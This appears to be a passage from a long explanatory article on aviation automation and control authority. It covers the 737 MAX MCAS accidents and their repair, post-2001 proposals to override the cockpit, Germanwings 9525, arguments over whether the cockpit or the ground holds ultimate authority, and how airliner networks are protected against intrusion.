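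Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed nose-down more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming back up, and the aircraft stayed under control. About a minute before the crash, he asked the first officer to take over. The last few MCAS commands were only partly corrected, and the aircraft lost about 5,000 feet in 20 seconds, according to preliminary data reported by Fortune (2018). All 189 people on board died.

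The captain's response worked even though he had not found the cause, but the aircraft stayed in the air only while someone kept making that response. The cut-out switches would have ended the cycle, but the crew never used them. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and the procedure for a runaway stabiliser described continuous trim movement, whereas MCAS paused after each command and whenever a pilot trimmed. AirInsight reproduces the KNKT's findings that nothing immediately linked the nose-down trim to that procedure, and that relying on crews to carry it out from memory was inappropriate.

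### Four months with a procedure as the safeguard

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that left the software unchanged. It described what a false angle-of-attack reading could cause, told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, and stressed that the cut-out switches must stay off for the rest of the flight. It noted that pilots could relieve the forces on the column with the electric trim before switching it off. Boeing started work on new software, but FlightGlobal reports that the company at first defended the existing design because pilots could disable MCAS with an established procedure.

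In December 2018, an FAA risk analysis estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. During those months, the safeguard was a written instruction that depended on the crew recognising the fault and following the steps in the right order.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

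On 10 March 2019, a MAX with 157 people on board left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Shortly after liftoff, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, about 59° higher than the right one. The stick shaker started, and the captain's speed and altitude readings fell below the true values.

The table combines information from the summary of the Ethiopian final report and the French comments on it, both on the BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* page. Tail position is in cockpit trim units of roughly one degree each, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

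| Time (UTC) | Tail position after event | Event |
|---|---|---|
| After liftoff | 5.6 | Left sensor fails and the stick shaker starts |
| Above 1,000 feet | 4.6 | Captain engages the autopilot at the third attempt; it disconnects after 33 seconds |
| After flaps retract | 2.1 | First MCAS command lasts nine seconds; captain pulls with more than 90 pounds and trims up for two seconds |
| 05:40:22 | 2.3 | Second command; captain trims up for nine seconds and the crew cut power to the trim |
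| 05:40:43 | 2.3 | Third command has no effect because the power is off |
| 05:43:21 | 1.0 | Fourth command lasts five seconds, with the power back on |
| 05:43:44 | Not given | Recorders stop |

The first officer had correctly suggested using the cut-out switches, which stopped MCAS. But the captain had offset only the second MCAS command, so most of the nose-down trim from the first remained. At that moment the aircraft was about 1,400 feet above the runway's elevation at 332 knots, and the captain was pulling with 80 pounds of force to hold it roughly level.

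For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots held the nose up by pulling back on their control columns. Whenever only one of them pulled, the nose dropped. The captain asked the first officer to try the trim wheel, and the first officer soon replied that it was not working. Aviation Safety Network attributes this to the force needed to turn the wheel. The engines were still near takeoff thrust, and the speed had passed the aircraft's limit of 340 knots, which made both the columns and the wheel harder to move.

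About 32 seconds before impact, someone briefly pressed the electric trim switches twice and the tail moved, so the crew had restored power to the electric trim, probably because they could not turn the manual trim wheel. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The pilots' combined pull fell from 100 to 78 pounds over 3.5 seconds, as the nose dropped from just above the horizon to nearly 8° below it.

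They could not raise it again. The summary of the final report gives a calculated column force of up to 110 pounds in the dive. The *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020), from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, gives a recorded force of up to 180 pounds. Both figures are several times the roughly 33 pounds that disconnected the A300's autopilot.

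#### Where the investigators disagree

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report in December 2022. The bureau gave one probable cause, which was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false angle-of-attack reading (quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*). According to CAPA, the bureau also criticised Boeing's training for pilots moving from the 737 NG to the MAX and the lack of a message telling the crew that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.

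The BEA agrees about the role of MCAS but thinks the report should also have covered the crew's actions, especially before MCAS first acted. Pilots are supposed to respond to the stick shaker with the stall recovery procedure, which includes switching off the autopilot and automatic thrust. The captain instead tried three times to engage the autopilot. When it engaged, it used the false speed data and started a descent. The automatic thrust stayed on but failed to change modes, so it never reduced the thrust, and the crew did not reduce it by hand. The BEA also criticizes the captain's limited use of the electric trim and the poor communication between the pilots. It believes the first officer, who had about 300 flying hours, was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started.

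After the Lion Air accident, Ethiopian Airlines had distributed the information about MCAS through an electronic document system. The BEA considers this inadequate because the airline could not check whether pilots had read and understood the information.

The NTSB also wanted the crew's performance listed among the causes. After the Ethiopian report omitted its comments, the NTSB (2022) published them itself in December 2022. A month later, the NTSB (2023) objected to further findings. The Ethiopian investigators had attributed the false reading to an electrical fault, but the NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor and broken off its vane. The sensor's manufacturer had tested various failures and concluded that only an impact could explain the data. The NTSB also called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading.

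The evidence for an impact looks stronger, but MCAS would have received false data either way. The French and American criticism of the crew is also well founded, since lower thrust and a longer press of the trim switch would have made the aircraft much easier to control. The case against the design is no weaker for this, because Boeing had made safety depend on crews doing these things promptly, and the Ethiopian pilots were the second crew in five months who did not, despite the directive.

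### What Boeing assumed about the crew

MCAS relied on one sensor because Boeing judged that pilots would recognise an unwanted command and correct it. On that basis, Boeing classified such a command in normal flight as a major failure rather than a hazardous or catastrophic one. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed a single sensor to cause it.

Boeing tested this judgement in a simulator. Its engineers made the tail move as MCAS would, and pilots responded to the turning trim wheel, the heavier column and the dropping nose. The engineers did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that could cause this movement, so the pilots never faced the reading's other effects. The NTSB compared the four assumptions behind the assessment with what the crews experienced. In the right-hand column, "all three flights" includes the Lion Air flight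 from Denpasar.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted command and counter it with the flight controls, without a special procedure | On all three flights, a stick shaker and speed and altitude disagreement alerts accompanied the trim movements; the Ethiopian crew also had a master caution alert |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian captain pulled with more than 90 pounds after the first command |
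| Pilots immediately trim away any heavy force on the column | He trimmed for two seconds after the first command, and the Lion Air crew did not fully correct the last few |
| Trained crews follow the memorised procedure | One crew used it after several commands and landed safely, one never used it, and one used it with the tail still out of trim |

FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. It treated heavy column forces after a failure as brief, on the assumption that the pilot would trim them away. The fixed delays in autopilot tests have a similar weakness.

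Boeing also had some evidence that a slow response could be disastrous. Congressional investigators later published a company record of a simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command and judged the result catastrophic. The assessment still depended on crews responding faster.

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to have Boeing reassess the MAX's safety, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners, and foreign regulators to consider doing likewise. It also asked the FAA to develop a sound method for testing these assumptions and to write it into its rules. In the last two recommendations, it asked the FAA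 to set design standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first when many alerts appear, and then to require such systems.

The NTSB compared these accidents with Air France 447, where the fault messages had not helped the crew either. But the Air France crew only had to stop making the situation worse, whereas the MAX crews had to stop a function that they could not see and that kept acting while they looked for the cause.

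### The repair

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and kept it out of service for 20 months. Boeing first focused on when MCAS activates and resets. The FAA then widened the review to the whole speed trim system and set a stricter principle that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the tail's trim must not depend on how quickly a crew completes a procedure.

MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act on their readings if they differ by more than 5.5°. The sensors differed by about 20° on the Lion Air flights and 59° on the Ethiopian flight, so this change alone would have prevented the unwanted commands. Boeing chose to lose MCAS when the sensors disagree rather than risk it acting on a false reading, which is sensible because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it.

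Two sensors can also fail in the same way, as they did on the Lufthansa A321 in 2014. Boeing therefore limited what MCAS can do even when the false readings match. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and using the trim switches no longer resets it. It also stops before the tail reaches a position where the elevators could not control the aircraft's pitch. Boeing says that a pilot can always override MCAS with the control column. The pilot's natural pull is therefore enough again to counter MCAS, without a diagnosis or a second pilot.

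The review also found that a very unlikely fault inside a flight control computer could run the trim motor, which would have required a quick response from the crew. Boeing now has the two computers monitor each other's trim commands and stop any wrong commands. It also separated some of the trim wiring and made the message that warns of disagreeing sensors work on every MAX. Previously, the message had worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

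The trim wheel and the cut-out switches remained. The FAA had Boeing calculate the forces on the wheel and check them in flight. The FAA also measured how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up. Boeing concluded that the wheel met the requirements up to the maximum operating speed. This does not prove that the Ethiopian crew could have turned theirs, because they were flying above that speed with the tail far out of trim. The FAA did not make Boeing restore the switches' earlier wiring, so cutting the power still disables the pilots' electric trim. The repair addresses this mainly by making it much less likely that a crew will need to cut the power.

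Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures, and US pilots had to complete special training, including simulator sessions, before flying the MAX again. An independent board of technical experts examined the redesign, and Boeing and the FAA adopted its recommendations. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) then replaced the 2018 directive and made the changes mandatory.

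The European regulator, EASA, did its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, under conditions set out in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). It also allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. Crews don't have to do this as quickly as they would disconnect an autopilot, and it removes a distraction that continued through almost all of both accident flights.

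A later proposal, SA-MCAS, would use a program to decide whether MCAS or the pilot should have control. Boeing's repair avoids that decision by making MCAS too weak to overpower the pilot.

### Changes in the law

The accidents also drew attention to how the FAA had certified the MAX. The agency delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* describes criticism of that arrangement and of commercial pressure at Boeing. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020.

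The act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. It also directed the FAA to require a new safety assessment when a manufacturer significantly changes an existing type, and to have the manufacturer update that assessment as the design changes further. This addresses a weakness in the MCAS assessment. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, it had pilots re-evaluate the function in the simulator but kept the same hazard classification.

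Another provision barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their crew alerting systems met current standards. The last two versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, were not ready by then. Congress exempted them that month on the condition that the 737-10 have an additional source of angle-of-attack data, which the computers calculate from other measurements, and a way for pilots to switch off a false stall warning. Within three years of the 737-10's certification, airlines must also add both features to MAX aircraft already in service. At the start of 2026, the FAA had not yet certified the 737-10, so the three-year period had not begun.

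When the FAA revised its general rules on safety assessment in 2024, it still let manufacturers count on a correct response from the crew where they could reasonably expect one. The NTSB had asked for a reliable way to test whether that expectation is true, which is harder to put into a rule than a limit on a sensor's failure rate. It had not asked the FAA to abandon the approach, and it would be difficult to certify any airliner without it.

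## Proposals to override the cockpit after the 2001 hijackings

Boeing modified the 737 MAX so that a pilot could always overpower MCAS with the control column. This makes an aircraft safer only if the person at the controls intends to fly it safely. On 11 September 2001, hijackers seized four US airliners. They flew three into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after passengers fought back.

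Inventors soon proposed mechanisms that would take control away from the cockpit in a way that nobody there could undo.

### Nelson's panic button

Douglas Nelson, an inventor in Lemon Grove, California, applied for a patent on 9 October 2001, four weeks after the attacks. In *Anti-hijacking System Operable In Emergencies To Deactivate On-board Flight Controls*, Nelson (2003) argued that existing defences were too weak. Hijackers could smash a lightweight cockpit door, and the government could not afford an air marshal on every flight. A pilot could set the transponder, which identifies the aircraft to controllers, to the hijacking code 7500, but this only alerted people on the ground.

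Nelson's patent, US 6,641,087, describes a module connected to the autopilot and the flight controls, which could be activated in two ways. Someone on board could press a panic button, which might be a covered switch or a portable unit carried by a flight attendant or air marshal. A ground station could also send a signal, which the module would check before acting on it. Staff at the station might learn of a hijacking from air traffic controllers, cockpit cameras, or passengers calling a national alert number.

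The module would then disconnect at least the control yoke, rudder pedals, engine controls, flap lever and landing gear lever. It would also block the autopilot's keypad but leave the autopilot working. Optional features included switching off the radios, so that hijackers could not make threats, and releasing a sleep-inducing gas in the cockpit. The autopilot would fly to an airport that the module or the ground station had chosen. Nelson preferred military airfields, which have long runways and people who can arrest the hijackers. The ground station could also operate individual controls, including the brakes and reverse thrust.

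The patent describes no way to cancel any of this. If a flight attendant pressed the button by mistake, the pilots would have no control until after landing, and might also have no radio to explain the mistake. Nelson suggested protecting the button with a passcode or fingerprint check. This would make misuse harder but would also slow down a pilot trying to press the button while hijackers were breaking through the cockpit door.

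The patent describes no prototype, and Google Patents lists it as expired because of unpaid fees.

### Boeing's uninterruptible autopilot

Five inventors at Boeing applied for a similar patent in February 2003, when US airlines were fitting bulletproof cockpit doors. In *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel of a vehicle*, Brown, Cameron and colleagues (2004) pointed out that pilots could still open such a door, and might do so if hijackers threatened the passengers. An air marshal might also hold back to protect someone. The inventors wanted to remove any human decision that threats could influence. If nobody on board could control the aircraft, hijackers would gain nothing by threatening the pilots.

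Pilots could start the system with a switch, and so could people at a remote site, such as an airline office, the FBI or a military centre. A sensor could also start it if someone tried to force the cockpit door. The sensor would respond only above a set force, so a passenger stumbling against the door would not trigger it.

The system would then disconnect the cockpit controls and fly a route that was stored on board, calculated by its own software, or sent from the ground. It could steer the aircraft away from cities, keep it circling, or land it at a military site. It would also alert the authorities and nearby aircraft.

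Boeing's system would bypass the circuit breakers in the cockpit so that nobody on board could cut its power. The patent application claimed any method of disabling onboard control, but the granted patent, US 7,142,971, covers only designs that switch to a power supply and a breaker or similar part that nobody on board can reach. The design deliberately removes a last resort that the 737 MAX crews had, which was to cut the power to a motor that was trimming the aircraft against them.

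In one version, only a ground crew could disengage the system, after the aircraft had landed and the threat was over. In another, officials could disengage it remotely during the flight once they were sure the aircraft was secure. The second version is better if the system has started by mistake, but it weakens the case for having the system, because hijackers could threaten passengers to pressure the officials instead of the pilots.

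Brown and colleagues do not report building or testing the system. It would have been hard to certify because US rules require that each pilot be able to disengage the autopilot quickly.

### SAFEE and SOFIA

European researchers got further with a project called Security of Aircraft in the Future European Environment. The European Union partly funded the project, which involved 32 organisations from 12 countries between 2004 and 2008. Its final report, SAFEE (2010), describes sensors that look for intruders, dangerous materials and suspicious behaviour in the cabin. Software combines their alerts with other information, estimates how likely various threats are, and advises the crew.

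The captain normally decides what to do, but if the software determines that the crew has lost control of the aircraft, it starts an Emergency Avoidance System that steers away from terrain and obstacles. This system blocks "all unauthorized input" to the flight controls and protects the electrical circuits, hydraulics and engine power. A second function would land the aircraft at a secure airport if neither pilot could regain control. The same software would start both functions, according to CORDIS's *Managing threats to aircraft safety*, a summary in the EU's research database. SAFEE studied the automatic landing only on paper.

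The design depends on telling authorised people from unauthorised ones. The software may send commands to the aircraft's systems only with a pilot's permission or after the people in the cockpit fail an identity check. The check could catch a hijacker in the captain's seat, but a pilot who intends to crash the aircraft would pass it.

The researchers tested the threat-assessment software on 20 pilots and 10 cabin crew members in a flight simulator in Amsterdam. A French police unit specialising in hijackings reviewed the six scenarios they wrote. One, "The Inside Job", was an attack with help from an insider. The researchers left it out of the trials because it produced no in-flight warning signs for the system to detect.

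#### An automatic return to the ground

A follow-up project, SOFIA, developed the automatic landing between 2006 and early 2010. Nine organisations took part, and *SOFIA Safe AutOmatic Flight Back and LandIng of Aircraft* (Herrería, 2009) gives the budget as just under 5 million euros. Once active, the function would ignore all commands from the cockpit, plan a route to a secure airport and land the aircraft there. *SOFIA Final Publishable Activity Report* (Herrería and Bueno, 2010) compares three ways of choosing the route.

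| Method | How it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The aircraft's computer chooses an airport and route, and sends them to the ground if a data link is available | Controllers predict the destination from the aircraft's path and clear other traffic |
| Negotiated | A ground station proposes a route, and the computer checks whether the aircraft can fly it | The computer uses its own route |
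| Military relay | A specially equipped military aircraft intercepts the flight and passes on a route from the ground | The computer uses its own route |

Air traffic controllers preferred the autonomous method. It is the fastest and simplest of the three, and resembles what they already do when an aircraft loses its radio. In the other two methods, the ground station could influence the destination but could not force the computer to accept a route the aircraft was unable to fly.

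The project tested the first two methods in simulators and on two light aircraft. The Polish I-23 Manager flew without negotiation, and the twin-engined Diamond DA42 negotiated its route with a facility run by DFS, Germany's air traffic control organisation. Controllers judged the procedures safe and workable. The tests covered planning the route, flying it and landing, but not the decision to take control from the pilots, where an error would be most dangerous.

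SOFIA's review of the certification rules found that most conflicts arose because the pilot had no part in controlling the aircraft. The rules assume that someone on board will notice a malfunction and take control if a critical system fails. It was also unclear who should certify the ground station. Herrería and Bueno concluded that Europe needed a ground authority that would take legal responsibility for the decisions and follow the aircraft until it landed. They did not expect the function to be in use before 2025. They also suggested using it on small aircraft and single-pilot flights. Light aircraft later gained automatic landing for use when the pilot is incapacitated.

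### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, an authorised pilot caused the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet, and the co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The autopilot flew the descent, and about ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing everyone on board.

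The captain had tried to break down the door, but airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after 2001 to resist forced entry. The crew can enter an emergency code on a keypad outside, but anyone inside can refuse entry even to a person who knows the code. A code that always worked would have let the captain in, but it would also let in a hijacker who forced a flight attendant to reveal it. After 2001, regulators had accepted the risk that someone inside could lock the crew out in order to keep hijackers from getting in.

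The earlier proposals would have had mixed results on this flight. SAFEE's identity check would have accepted the co-pilot. Nelson's portable panic button would have worked if a flight attendant had been carrying one and pressed it in time. Boeing's door sensor might have worked by accident, because the captain's blows to the door would have looked like an attack, and the system would have taken control from the co-pilot.

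A harmless event could also trigger that sensor. Driscoll and colleagues describe a commuter flight on which a broken latch trapped the captain in the lavatory. He asked a passenger to tell the crew, and the passenger banged on the cockpit door and shouted. The crew suspected a hijacking, kept the door shut and reported the threat by radio. The captain eventually broke out and the flight continued normally. With Boeing's sensor, the banging might have locked both pilots out of the controls for the rest of the flight.

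#### The response to the crash

In April 2015, the head of DFS, which had been one of SOFIA's partners, called for technology that would let people on the ground take control of an airliner in an emergency. The German pilots' union, Vereinigung Cockpit, doubted that this would be an improvement, because the pilots on board have the information they need to make decisions.

Regulators concentrated on the people in the cockpit instead. Within days, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people there at all times. In 2016, it let airlines use their own risk assessments to decide whether to do this, and Lufthansa's airlines dropped the practice the following year. Vereinigung Cockpit had argued that the practice created risks because crews had to open the cockpit door more often or for longer.

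France's BEA found that the co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms and had hidden it from his employer. It recommended better medical follow-up, clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and support for pilots who fear losing their licence. Since 2021, EU rules have required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying for the company and to give them access to a support programme. These measures would not stop a pilot who had already begun a descent, but they also do not create a new way to seize an aircraft.

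### The argument about ultimate authority

Driscoll and colleagues argued in 2017 that no design can protect against both a hostile pilot and a hostile ground crew. The argument applies to any system that lets a ground crew overrule the pilot.

Giving the ground crew control when the pilot is suicidal, and the pilot control when an attacker has seized the ground station, would require someone or something to judge which situation it is. Whoever or whatever makes that judgement can decide who flies the aircraft, and so has ultimate authority. If a second judge could overrule the first, the second would have that authority, and the same problem would remain.

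Suppose the ground crew reports that the pilot is suicidal and orders the aircraft to ignore the cockpit. The pilot replies that intruders have taken over the ground station. The aircraft's computer could receive the same messages whichever of them is lying. If it has only those messages to go on, a fixed rule must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

| Situation | If the cockpit has ultimate authority | If the ground has ultimate authority |
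|---|---|---|
| Hostile pilot, loyal ground crew | Pilot can crash the aircraft | Ground crew can intervene |
| Loyal pilot, hostile ground crew | Pilot can refuse the commands | Ground crew can crash the aircraft |

Designers therefore have to choose between the two columns, and their choice lasts for the life of the design. In the slide presentation *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance*, Driscoll marks the two cases as "mutually exclusive" and adds that solving the first creates the second.

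Driscoll and colleagues see no reason to trust the ground crew more than the pilot. Someone on the ground would survive a crash they caused, and could crash more than one aircraft.

Ground controllers would also need authority over much more than steering. Driscoll notes that a hostile pilot could lower the landing gear at high speed, set the flaps differently on each wing, or pull critical circuit breakers in the cockpit ceiling. A system that could prevent all of this would have to control nearly everything a pilot controls, so an attacker who captured it would gain the same control. The system would be needed on very few flights, but every flight of an aircraft that carried it would be at risk of capture. Leaving full authority in the cockpit therefore seems less risky, although nobody has reliable rates for attacks by hostile pilots or attacks on such a system.

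### Possible ways round the argument

One reply is to require several people to approve the transfer. Driscoll and colleagues consider using more than one ground crew, each with its own radio link to the aircraft. Driscoll says that a second crew can improve integrity but not availability. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that an attacker controls any one crew on one occasion in 1,000, and that each crew is unreachable on one occasion in 100. If two fully independent crews must agree, an attacker controls both on only one occasion in a million, but at least one crew is unreachable on about one occasion in 50, which makes a rescue impossible. An attacker could also compromise something the crews share, such as the office that issues their credentials.

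This makes a hostile takeover much harder, but it gives final authority to the group and to whoever decides who belongs to it. Including the pilot in the group does not help, because a hostile pilot would refuse. The group also has to act quickly. On the Germanwings flight, it would have had about ten minutes to notice the descent, rule out an ordinary emergency and agree.

The trigger could also be kept on board, as with Nelson's panic button. If the aircraft has no receiver for commands from the ground, a distant attacker cannot directly start the system. However, a hostile pilot would not press the button, so someone in the cabin needs one too. That person can then take control away from the pilots, and so can a hijacker who seizes the button. If the aircraft responds by flying itself to a safe airport, the hijacker can force a landing but cannot use the aircraft as a weapon. This is better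 than handing the controls to a person, as long as the automation works and no emergency arises that needs a pilot.

Once started, SOFIA's autonomous method needs no commands from the ground, so an attacker at a ground station could not choose the destination, and jamming the radio link would not stop the landing. Authority moves to the program, and in practice to the people who write it, maintain its list of airports and decide what triggers it. If the program makes a mistake, for example by choosing a blocked runway, the pilots can see the problem but can't correct it.

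A program that could only refuse to fly into terrain, whoever gives the command, might avoid some of these problems. It could have stopped the Germanwings descent, and it would stop a hostile ground crew from doing the same thing. This is consistent with the argument of Driscoll and colleagues, who allow the ultimate authority to be a machine. It also shows that a design can offer some protection against both a hostile pilot and a hostile ground crew if it has evidence that neither can falsify, such as a correct map and position. The program would not stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft or shutting down its engines. It could also block a loyal pilot when its data is false, much as the computers on Qantas 72 did not respond to the captain's sidestick for about two seconds.

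The last option is a physical switch that disconnects the whole system. It reliably protects a loyal crew from a hostile ground station or a faulty computer, because no message can close a circuit that someone has opened by hand. If the switch is in the cockpit, a hostile pilot can use it too, and the cockpit again has ultimate authority. If it is in the cabin or a locked equipment bay, whoever can reach it has that authority. Leaving the system disconnected until it is needed does not work either, because, as Driscoll and colleagues observe, neither a collapsed pilot nor a hostile one would switch it on.

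## Keeping intruders out of the flight controls, 2008 to 2026

An attacker who cannot get into the cockpit might still try to reach the flight controls through the aircraft's data networks. Older airliners offered few ways to do this because their flight computers had few connections to anything else. Boeing's 787, which entered service in 2011, had networks that linked flight control, airline business and passenger entertainment systems. A pilot can take over from a faulty autopilot only if the switches and the computers behind them work as designed, so regulators had to consider who else might reach those parts.

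### Three networks and their gateways

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008) for the 787 divide the aircraft's networks into three domains. The aircraft control domain contains flight control, navigation and other systems needed for safe flight. The airline information domain supports the airline's business and administration. The passenger information and entertainment domain includes the seat screens and internet access.

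Completely separating the networks would be safest, but some data has to pass between them. The map on a passenger's screen needs the aircraft's position, and mechanics want data from the engines. A gateway is a device that joins two networks and controls what passes between them.

Some gateways let data through in only one direction. Many airliners use a data connection called ARINC 429, on which one device transmits and the others only receive. A passenger map that receives the aircraft's position this way cannot send anything back. Other gateways carry traffic both ways and filter it with software, for instance by accepting only certain kinds of message from certain senders. The filter may contain mistakes, and it cannot verify that a correctly formatted message is true.

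Data going into the control domain needs the most care. The FAA (2007) published a companion set of conditions five days earlier, covering access from outside the aircraft. Boeing planned to let airlines send software and databases to the 787 electronically and then load them into its control and airline domains. Someone who altered such a file before it reached the aircraft would not have to get past the passenger network. The FAA's examples of protection include checking users' identities, limiting what each user can access, and storing the correct software on secured servers.

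### What an intruder would have to alter

When a pilot presses the disconnect button, the signal travels along wiring, usually to a computer. The result also depends on the actuator, the device that moves a control surface. Designs differ between aircraft types, so the table shows in general terms what someone would have to change at each point to stop a pilot from taking over.

| Part | What an intruder would have to alter | What might still give the pilot control |
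|---|---|---|
| Disconnect button | The switch itself, by hand | The other pilot's button, or force on the controls |
| Wiring | A wire or connector, by hand | The other pilot's button, if its wiring is separate |
| Autopilot computer | Its software, so that it ignores the button | A direct circuit from the button to the servo, or force on the controls |
| Fly-by-wire computers | The software in several computers, including the channels that check it | Backup computers with different software, or mechanical trim on aircraft that have it |
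| Actuator | Its electronics, or the orders that reach it | Other control surfaces, or a switch that cuts its power |

An attacker with only network access cannot break a switch or cut a wire, so altered software cannot keep the autopilot connected if the disconnect button directly interrupts the power that connects the servo to the controls. If the button only sends a request to a computer, the pilot depends on that computer's software to disconnect the autopilot.

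On a fly-by-wire Airbus, the primary and secondary computers run different software, so an intruder would have to develop more than one attack. The difference would help less if all the computers received their software from the same compromised server or maintenance laptop.

An intruder could also do harm without touching the takeover mechanism. They could leave the tail out of trim, as happened at Nagoya, or give false data to computers that are working properly, as a sensor did on the 737 MAX flights.

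### The conditions for the Boeing 787

When the FAA reviewed the 787, its rules did not cover unauthorised access to an aircraft's networks. It therefore issued special conditions, which are rules for one design with a feature that the general regulations did not anticipate. Under the condition for the passenger network, the design "shall prevent all inadvertent or malicious changes to" the other two domains, and all adverse effects on them, from any point in the passenger domain.

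Airbus objected that nobody could demonstrate this for the whole life of an aircraft, because threats change too quickly. It thought the only sure way to comply was to separate the passenger network physically, without even a shared satellite link, which it considered impractical. It wanted manufacturers to analyse the risks and be allowed to keep weaknesses that posed an acceptable safety risk. The FAA kept the wording and confirmed that it allowed no harmful changes, but said that technology existed for sharing equipment without letting unauthorised people affect the aircraft.

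The FAA was more flexible about access from outside. It accepted that some weaknesses might remain, and said that it might have to assess them case by case. Airbus had noticed another problem in the draft of these conditions, which required Boeing to minimise the likelihood of three outcomes that resembled the definition of a major failure. Safety rules allow major failures at a limited rate, so a manufacturer could have read this as permitting a limited rate of successful attacks, even though an attack might have much worse effects. The FAA agreed that Boeing needed to analyse the threats themselves, and left the three outcomes out of the final version.

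The US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, asked for a backup way for the crew to cut off passengers' access to these systems. The FAA allowed Boeing to include one but did not require it, because it preferred to let the manufacturer choose the protection. A system that detects suspicious activity could cut off access itself or alert the crew so they could do it. A manual switch alone would be of limited use, because the crew might not know that someone had broken in.

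Airbus also pointed out that security depends on airlines and mechanics as well as on the design. For example, an unauthorised passenger might use a control panel meant for cabin crew. The FAA replied that Boeing could include procedures for operators in its design and that airlines were already required to follow those procedures. Europe later regulated the organisations directly.

### Public claims of intrusion

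#### Chris Roberts, 2015

In April 2015, an FBI agent applied for a warrant to search equipment belonging to Chris Roberts, a security researcher from Colorado. According to the application, Roberts had told agents that he got into airliners' entertainment systems 15 to 20 times between 2011 and 2014. On one flight, he supposedly also reached a computer that manages thrust and made an engine respond to a climb command, which moved the aircraft sideways.

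Roberts told the magazine Wired that the FBI had taken a paragraph from long discussions out of context. He had earlier told Wired that he had made an aircraft climb, but only in a simulation. The FBI also reported signs of tampering with electronics under seats near his on a flight that April, but he denied responsibility. Boeing responded that entertainment systems receive position data but are isolated from the systems that perform critical functions.

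The application does not identify the flight on which the engine supposedly responded, and nobody has published flight recorder data that would confirm it. Tampering under a seat would at most show that Roberts had access to the entertainment system. The only public evidence that he crossed from there to a system that controls thrust is the FBI's account of what he said.

#### The Boeing 757 test, 2016

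The US Department of Homeland Security bought a Boeing 757 for security research. According to Avionics magazine, Robert Hickey, who managed the work, told a conference in November 2017 that his team had broken into the parked aircraft's systems by radio in September 2016, two days after getting access to it. He said the team had established a presence on its systems without anyone touching the aircraft or helping from inside. The details were classified.

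Boeing had observed the test and said it had not identified any vulnerabilities in the 757 or its other aircraft. The department said the test had taken place in an artificial environment.

These statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which system the team reached. Access to a communications unit would fit Hickey's description without letting anyone affect the flight controls. His account is stronger evidence than the Roberts claim because he was a government official describing a planned test that the manufacturer had watched. But it does not show that anyone could fly the aircraft remotely or stop its pilots from flying it.

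#### The 787's software, 2019

Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found software for the Boeing 787 on an unprotected Boeing server and analysed it. In August 2019, he reported flaws in a component between the 787's less trusted networks and its avionics, the electronic systems used to fly and operate the aircraft. He argued that an attacker might be able to use the flaws as a step towards the avionics, but he had no aircraft to test this on. Boeing said it had tried his scenarios in a laboratory and on a 787, and that other protections had stopped them.

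Santamarta's work is good evidence that a gateway component can contain flaws, but it does not show that an attacker could get through every layer. Outsiders cannot check Boeing's tests.

#### GAO's finding

In July 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in *Aviation Cybersecurity* that there had been "no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics", but that growing connections to other systems were creating more opportunities for such attacks.

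This finding deserves some weight because GAO spent almost two years on the audit and consulted regulators, airlines and avionics manufacturers. It covers only reported attacks, so there may have been one that nobody detected or disclosed. The 757 test does not contradict it, because that test was research, not an attack. The audit also describes incidents in the wider aviation industry that exploited outdated software, default passwords and poor separation between networks, weaknesses that are also common in ordinary offices.

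### The security process step by step

In 2007, Airbus asked for an agreed method of analysing these risks. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, developed one and published its current form in 2014 as DO-326A and ED-202A, which are technically identical. The method is used alongside the ordinary safety assessment.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to let pilots send a route from a tablet to the flight management system.

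1. The manufacturer writes a plan for the security side of certification and agrees it with the regulator.
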